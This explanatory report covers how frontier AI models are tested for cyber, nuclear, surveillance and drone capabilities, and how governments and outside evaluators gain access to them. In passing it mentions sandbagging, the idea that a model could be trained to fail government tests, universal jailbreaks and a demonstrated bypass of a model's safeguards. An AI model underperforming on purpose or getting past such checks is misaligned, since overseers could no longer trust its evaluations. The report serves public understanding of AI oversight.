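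Companies' thresholds also took scale into account. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework proposed going further by measuring how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. Evaluators still mostly report whether a model succeeded at a cyber test. When they give costs, such as $50 for the run on Zero Energy, they usually treat them as secondary to the main result.

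The NCSC treated that result as a warning about what comes next. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day AISI announced the result, told organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Both steps would help against the crude attacks of the autumn and against a model like Astra. Detection is less certain to keep working, because defenders could spot the autumn's attacks only when they were noisy. Irregular found almost no progress in stealth between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but a large rise in the stealth score would suggest that defenders were about to lose one of their main advantages.

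## Tests for nuclear, conventional weapons and intelligence risks

A company can write and grade its own hacking tests using public software, but it can't do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the information needed to write the questions or recognise a dangerous answer is classified. In addition, the main actors are states, whose resources and plans are secret. States also do most intelligence work and conventional weapons development, but Anthropic has found ways to test some of the skills involved using public data and simulations.

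### Why nuclear risk is hard to test

A modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond non-state groups, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a paper from a disarmament centre in Vienna. They might manage a cruder device, so experts generally regard access to nuclear material as their main obstacle. A test of nuclear knowledge, built like the biology tests, could therefore measure something that doesn't hold these groups back. Knowledge may matter more to a state that already has the material, but judging how much a model would help such a state requires people who know how weapons programmes work.

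In 2025 the Vienna centre and the Frontier Model Forum brought nuclear security experts together with AI developers, two groups that had had little contact. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises the results. The participants concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities, to avoid the secrets of weapon design. They thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones, mainly by gathering public information that once took great effort to collect. Some doubted that the newest models added much, since older software could also sift large amounts of data.

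Secrecy still limits this approach. The Forum notes that much of the information about how facilities are protected is sensitive or classified, and that without it developers struggle to trace paths to harm, design tests and set thresholds. The Forum wants tests that use no classified information, but in January 2026 it still listed them as possible future work. The approach also doesn't cover help to a state that has its own material. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the facilities may be more useful than testing the models. That seems sensible for theft and sabotage, since better security works against attackers whatever AI model they use, if any.

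### Testing inside the classified world

Anthropic gave its model to people with security clearance for testing. Its partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began in April 2024 and became public that November, in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that the staff could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

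Anthropic shared what it had learned about identifying and reducing risks in other CBRN fields, and NNSA adapted this to nuclear weapons. NNSA's staff could compare the model's answers with information that no company employee was allowed to see. They looked in the answers for knowledge relevant to both nuclear and radiological risks.

Outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public doesn't know what NNSA asked, how well Claude answered or what result would have caused alarm. The method also looks slow. The pilot took about ten months and covered two named models, while OpenAI has since released flagship models eight weeks apart. Better infrastructure may help. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret nuclear information, also built with Amazon,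 although the announcement was about the agency's computing in general.

Secrecy can also distort the few results that emerge. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a milder account from an unnamed official, who said the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

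### What the nuclear partnership made public

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's launch in August 2025.

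NNSA couldn't share its secrets, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it was correct 96.2% of the time.

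Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear matters presumably has an innocent reason. Only around 80 of the roughly 300 prompts would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. But if fewer than 1% of real conversations were harmful, most of the conversations it flagged would be harmless.

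Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who hadn't been told it was running.

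Heidy Khlaaf calls the project "security theater". She is a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model has only the information in its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. Her argument is strong for specific secrets but weaker if the danger lies in combining public facts, which worried the experts in the Vienna workshops. Only someone with clearance can tell whether a combination of public facts comes close to a secret, so the red teaming was worth doing even if it found nothing.

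Khlaaf's objection is hard to settle because the published numbers measure how well Anthropic can detect suspicious conversations, not how much Claude could help a weapons programme. NNSA helped build the classifier, which suggests that it took the risk seriously, though it might have done so purely as a precaution.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. Experts will review any material from the Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream before it is made public, because the Forum worries about spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it.

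Nuclear risk has since become less visible in Anthropic's own reports. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one section. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's (2026) autumn summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also give chemical and biological findings but no nuclear ones. Readers can't tell from these documents whether NNSA tested the models.

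The arrangement is also voluntary, and relations between Anthropic and parts of the government have deteriorated. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so the ruling needn't affect its work, but a company that depends on a government agency for a test could lose it in a political dispute.

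### How companies class these risks

OpenAI places nuclear and radiological risk among its Research Categories, the tier below the risks it tracks closely. Its concern is that a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or gain access to a nuclear one without being detected. OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds for this category, but says it might respond to such a capability by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. For now, it promises to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries where it can.

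Google includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes them in its list of systemic risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). But a company can assess "CBRN" risk almost entirely with biology questions, so nuclear and radiological risks may get little testing.

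These policies cover conventional weapons and intelligence work even less. OpenAI lists neither as a tracked or research category. Anthropic names weapons development as an example under its threshold for automated research, but that threshold applies to AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up, so a model could be very useful to a small group building drones and still be far below it.

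### Finding and locating people

Anthropic published its first detailed tests in these areas in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) bases its threat model on the claim that much of what protects people from surveillance is the cost of paying skilled analysts to search data that is already public or cheap to buy. If a model can do that work, small groups could attempt it for the first time, and states could use data they had never had the staff to examine.

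One test used social media posts from two fictional protest movements. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person around two and a half hours just to read. The model finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Because the posts were artificial and sometimes repetitive, Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do in a real investigation.

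Other tests used real data with known answers. In one, models had to estimate where 6,000 public photographs were taken, without searching the internet. In another, they had to estimate where 1,697 anonymised Twitter users lived, using a week of their posts from a 2010 research collection.

Anthropic compared the models' ability to locate photographs with that of people who play GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, compared with 37 km for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene, which gave them more information than the models had. The players were also skilled hobbyists rather than intelligence analysts with professional tools.

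The share of photographs placed within 1 km is a better guide to the threat than the median error, since an error of 37 km wouldn't lead anyone to a particular person. It also changes the ranking. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, had about twice the median error of Claude Opus 5, but it placed 16.7% of photographs within 1 km, almost as many as Opus 5's 18.0%. Mythos Preview placed 23.7% within 1 km.

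All the models did about equally well on the Twitter posts. At least one of the six placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home, although Anthropic thinks 23 of these were mostly lucky guesses. Most of the other 112 had more or less stated where they were. Anthropic checked that the models hadn't memorised the collection, and it blocked searches that would have retrieved it. It also restricted searches to protect the users' privacy, which probably lowered the scores. Even so, the models regularly tried to work out who the users were to locate them.

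### Software for simulated weapons

Anthropic's weapons tests concern the software that controls small drones. Models wrote code for a simulated drone that had to reach a target, release a load over a target, or work out its location when satellite navigation was unreliable. After each simulated flight, the models received the kind of data an engineer would have. They could revise their code a limited number of times. The table compares the location tests with the test of reaching a target.

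| Model | Photographs, median error | Twitter users, median error | Drone reaches target, easiest setting | Drone reaches target, all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26 km | 15% | 1.6% |

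Opus 5 was well behind the Mythos models at locating photographs but did better than them on the drone task. Anthropic attributes this partly to how Opus 5 works, such as making smaller changes between flights. A developer that tested only the model with the best general knowledge would have underestimated what its models could do with the drone. Small differences in the table mean little. Each model's 60 flights in the easiest setting came from only five separate attempts to write the software, so a gap between 70% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

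The settings ranged widely in difficulty, so the tests should stay useful for a while. In the easiest version of the release task, even Sonnet 5 succeeded on 92% of flights, while in the hardest, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% and no other model exceeded 7%. All the models failed the hardest navigation setting.

Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces trials with real hardware, and that access to materials and manufacturing still limits what attackers can build. But it calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a real engineer could combine a model with internet research, existing software and physical tests. That is a fair description of the code a model might help write, but it is less convincing for working weapons, because the simulation was much simpler than the real world and software that succeeds in it might fail outdoors.

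Anthropic also did not measure uplift. It did not compare how engineers performed on the drone tasks with and without a model, so the scores can't show how much time or expertise Claude would save them.

These tests are not yet early-warning evaluations in the strict sense, because Anthropic has not tied them to a level at which it would act. The first warning came from real misuse of Claude, which Anthropic described in a report published alongside the tests. The misuse included surveillance and cyberattacks, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), as well as military targeting and missile development, according to Trevithick's *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (2026). Anthropic says it built classifiers to block weapons work after finding this kind of misuse. The tests can now measure how quickly the underlying skills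 are improving.

### Whose advantage a test measures

Armies and intelligence agencies lawfully use the skills these tests measure. In August 2025, Anthropic was advertising special Claude models for US national security customers and a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense. A model that links anonymous accounts could help police find a kidnapper or help a dictatorship find protesters, and its test score would be the same in either case.

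Many governments regard drones as essential to their defence, whereas hardly anyone claims a legitimate need for a biological weapon. A developer therefore can't treat every rise in a model's drone-related capability as a rise in danger, and refusing all help with drones would also turn away lawful users. Classifiers have trouble telling lawful uses from unlawful ones, so Anthropic expects its own to be imperfect.

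Who benefits from a model depends on what each side lacks. A small group may gain expert analysis it could never have hired someone to do, but still be unable to build the weapon. A state with factories and large stores of data may gain more from the same model, because it lacked only skilled labour. Anthropic expects both effects and doesn't estimate which is larger.

It does draw the political conclusion that democracies should protect their lead in advanced chips to slow the spread of authoritarian AI. The tests give this only limited support. The Chinese models trailed the best American ones on the harder tasks and came close on some others, but the tests don't show what any army would gain from using either. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it competes with the developers of the Chinese models.

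Anthropic's concern extends to democracies. Mass surveillance used to require many people, and laws written with that limit in mind may be inadequate once software can do the work. According to Finley, the company had also raised concerns about how the US military would use its AI. A government that tests a model for this kind of risk may also gain power by using it.

It is also unclear whether better models would help the people being watched. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know whether privacy and physical security offer defenders a similar advantage. Someone who learns that their old photographs reveal where they live can delete them, but not the copies that other people have made.

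## Testing by governments and outside evaluators

Classified knowledge is the most obvious thing a government can add to a company's own testing. It covers how weapons work and what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The National Nuclear Security Administration used classified knowledge to judge Claude's answers.

Outside evaluators also have less to lose than developers from a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that independent testers can choose which risks to examine as well as check a company's claims. They can also compare several companies' models by giving them the same test, as AISI did on its cyber ranges. System cards seldom allow such comparisons because each developer picks its own tests and settings.

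This independence is incomplete. AISI has no power to demand access to a model, and it describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers. A tester that relies on a company's goodwill for early access has a reason to be tactful. AISI also thought the science was too immature for an outside test to certify that a model was safe.

### How a pre-release test works

AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging partly by the computing power used to train them. The developer then arranges access. Between May and August 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. That work mainly tested safeguards against biological misuse, but capability tests also need models without guardrails.

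AISI planned its testing in three tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they show a worrying rise in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks tailoring prompts and tools to the model, studying individual successes and failures, and bringing in some experts. A large jump in capability can justify several weeks of full red teaming, sometimes with a human uplift trial. AISI called this plan an ideal and did not know how well the quick tests would predict the slow ones.

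In practice, testers have often had less time than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On AISI's schedule, that is enough time to run the automated tests but perhaps not to finish the report on them.

The testers give their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. AISI's examples of such findings include attacks that the safeguards should block, and subjects on which a model complies with openly harmful requests. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after tests that CAISI, the American testing centre, ran with AISI. Findings about safeguards are easier to act on than findings about capability, because a developer can repair a faulty filter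 more easily than it can remove an ability.

### How access limits what a test can find

Charnock and colleagues divide an outside tester's access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the test lasts. Access to the model is "black-box" if testers can only ask it questions and read its answers, "grey-box" if they can also see some of its internal calculations or train it further, and "white-box" if they can inspect and change everything inside it. The paper combines model access, disclosure and testing time into three overall access levels.

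| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
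| AL2 | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its words | Also how the company ran its own tests and configured the model | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

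If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 1% of the time, a tester with black-box access has about a 37% chance of never seeing it in 100 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), and needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each next word can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This calculation only works for answers the tester can write down in advance, so it helps more with short factual questions than with a long cyberattack.

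Access also limits what testers can do about sandbagging. The best-supported remedy is further training, which testers can use only at AL2 and above.

Testers can make subtle mistakes when they lack information. For example, a tester who doesn't know a model's standing instructions may mistake a refusal for inability. Developers can also say whether their own results agree with the tester's. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Full reports and transcripts would let a tester see whether the company had run its own tests badly.

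The 20 business days come from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which treats that length of time as appropriate for most evaluations. By this standard, the outside tests of Sonnet 4.5 fell below the lowest level, whatever else the testers received. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 now. They report that nobody had yet tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

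Companies do have reasons to hesitate. Deeper access makes it easier to steal a model or reconstruct its design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Testing through a connection to the developer's own servers, or on its premises, removes much of this danger. The delay is harder to avoid. Twenty business days, or four weeks, is half the gap between OpenAI's flagship releases in the summer of 2026. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the version it releases is not quite the one that was tested.

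### Washington changes the rules

In early May 2026, American pre-release testing was voluntary and ran mainly through CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updates to those Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed the security agencies to develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capability, a model dangerous only in biology would apparently not be covered.

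The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners may get a model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The 30 days is a maximum, whereas the European Code's 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) is a minimum. The order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval for a new model.

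The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo, that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The Journal also reported that CAISI was to pause its public reports on models but keep testing them.

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. A Commerce Department export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it exposed only minor, known flaws that other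 public models could also find.

According to Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none found a method that broadly defeated them. This testing still gave Anthropic little protection. The two sides disagreed about how serious a narrow failure was, and they had no agreed standard for judging that.

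On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a few approved organisations, according to Stratfor, and both models were available again on 1 July. At the administration's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

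The voluntary framework was ready by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details.

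Attempts to get the US government's secret AI evaluation framework released have mostly failed. In September, organisations from the left and the right requested it in a joint letter, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, the Trump administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made in the lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

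### Who tests first

In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Reuters relayed the story in a report that Deccan Chronicle published as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Russian news site INFOX.ru credits Politico by name in *США попросили OpenAI и Anthropic отложить доступ Британии к новым моделям ИИ* (2026).

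The reports give two reasons. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the first as "because they're American companies". The second was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That makes some sense for a model that finds software flaws, since agencies would want to repair their own systems before more people had it. But the delay could have been long, since a four-week British test after a 30-day American review would have ended about two months after the model was ready for testing.

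The request may not explain everything Anthropic did. Semafor reported on 9 September, more than two weeks before the Politico story, that the company had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes a second refusal within a month. Either the request came well before it was reported, or Anthropic had its own reasons for the first refusal. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request (Коммерсантъ, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). An AISI test might have provided the outside opinion on chemical and biological risks that reviewers found missing for that model.

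Washington soon backed down. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give AISI early access. AISI later reported results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so cooperation seems to have resumed, but it may not be secure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the unpublished framework forbids developers to share models with foreign governments.

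### Should the tests be secret?

Governments have good reasons to hide test questions. A realistic question about an attack can reveal what officials fear or where defences are weak. Developers can also train their models on published questions, which inflates the score. A developer that wanted to avoid a government review could instead train its model to fail the questions.

Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot catch mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Hacking tests can go from hard to useless within months, and the public could not tell if this happened to the classified benchmark. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the order for creating a government benchmark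 that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark can do that.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the benchmark. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the rules around it. The administration could describe who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling", as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Developers in the programme can already see the framework, so withholding it from the public doesn't stop them from aiming just below a threshold.

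AISI shows that a tester can keep its tasks private and still publish results, methods and known weaknesses. For tests too sensitive for this approach, the federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

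### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

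| | Assessment | Disclosure | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks under a published safety framework | Publish a summary of the assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
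| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, with a new state office to oversee it | Report within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluate models that pose systemic risks, normally with independent outside evaluators | Send a detailed report to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither state law requires developers to submit their models to outside testers. California's requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside testers, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. Both laws allow developers to choose their own tests and to redact trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety.

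The Code goes further and requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these meanings to their three levels and conclude that AL1 is the minimum, though they accept that others may interpret the Code differently. The Code also excuses a company from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

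State laws may face a federal challenge. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, and a bipartisan draft bill in June would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can cite its record. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, though no law requires it. The institute fears that officials with coercive powers would block models' release to extract political concessions. Companies may also share more with a partner than with a regulator. In 2025, for example, OpenAI showed AISI unreleased safeguards, which no American law required it to do.

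A voluntary system is weak because a company can leave it whenever it likes, as Anthropic's refusals in September showed. It also tends to examine the developers most willing to cooperate, who may not be the most dangerous. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He wants compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, a step towards the compulsory reporting Arnold wants.

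The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the US federal framework voluntary "in name only". The June directive supports this view, since a company that knows the government can shut off its product has a strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under a statute, developers would at least know what evidence counts and how to contest a decision.

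A law can require testing without setting a pass mark. For example, it could give testers access to the model and four weeks to test it, and require the developer to publish its response to what they find. AISI's view that tests can't yet certify safety is no argument against such a law, though it is a good argument against one that bans or clears models on a single score.

Congress has passed neither kind of law. As of 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government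 evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

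## What happened when the tests gave a warning

No American law specifies what a company must do when a test gives a warning, so companies have decided for themselves, under policies they wrote. There are four main public cases, three from 2025 and one from August 2026. The companies added safeguards each time, but a company paused work only in the last case. In all four, the company first acted because it couldn't rule out that a model was above a threshold, though it hadn't shown that it was.

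### Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but that models in the near future might. It began putting the protections in place before it had a model that required them, as Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections.

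Anthropic had still not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections. Its policy applied them to any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents activating them early as a chance to test and refine them before they were needed.

One set of measures limits misuse. Classifiers check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, tricks that repeatedly get past a model's defences, because an attacker would need a long series of answers rather than a single fact. The other set, more than 100 security controls, is designed to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data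 can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them out would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice.

Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them, but that didn't happen. By February 2026, the company was still uncertain whether models that had approached its thresholds had passed them, and its new policy made the protections a lasting commitment.

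The decision also showed that Anthropic had fallen behind on planning for the next level. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 was released had no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections, a conclusion outsiders could not check.

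### OpenAI's forecast in biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that coming models would reach its High level in biology, but it gave no exact date, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to reach that level. He was more worried about people reproducing known threats than about new ones, and he wanted "near perfection" from the company's systems, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*.

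The tests could not provide anything close to that. Twenty-nine days after the forecast, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated it as High and switched on the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

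Fourteen months later the High rating in biology was still precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High capability, but that two of those three may be saturated. On one exam-style test, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra refused many questions and answered 63% correctly, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on ability, which raised the score to 90%, so whether Astra passed depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. The company adds that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

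### Google's alerts

Google DeepMind's models have reached its alert thresholds in two areas. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Google needed more study to say whether the model had also reached the Critical level. It still released Deep Think, with extra safeguards, and argued in an internal safety case that these safeguards dealt with the risks it had found.

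In November, Google reported that its later analysis showed Deep Think had not reached the Critical level. This is the only one of the four cases in which a company later cleared the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also places the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Google changed its definitions between the two reports. In August, the Critical level referred to a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, but by November it referred to uplift that would add to the expected harm at severe scale.

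The new standard may well be better, since knowledge alone does not show that an attack would succeed. Google also had preliminary results from a laboratory trial, so it did not have to infer laboratory performance from written questions. Still, one model triggered Google's alert, and a later model with at least as much measured knowledge did not. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would think that the danger had fallen. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, so the change of definition had little practical effect on that release.

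The cyber alert has lasted longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold, and Google responded with safeguards and more frequent tests. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did too. Google found that none of these models had reached the Critical level.

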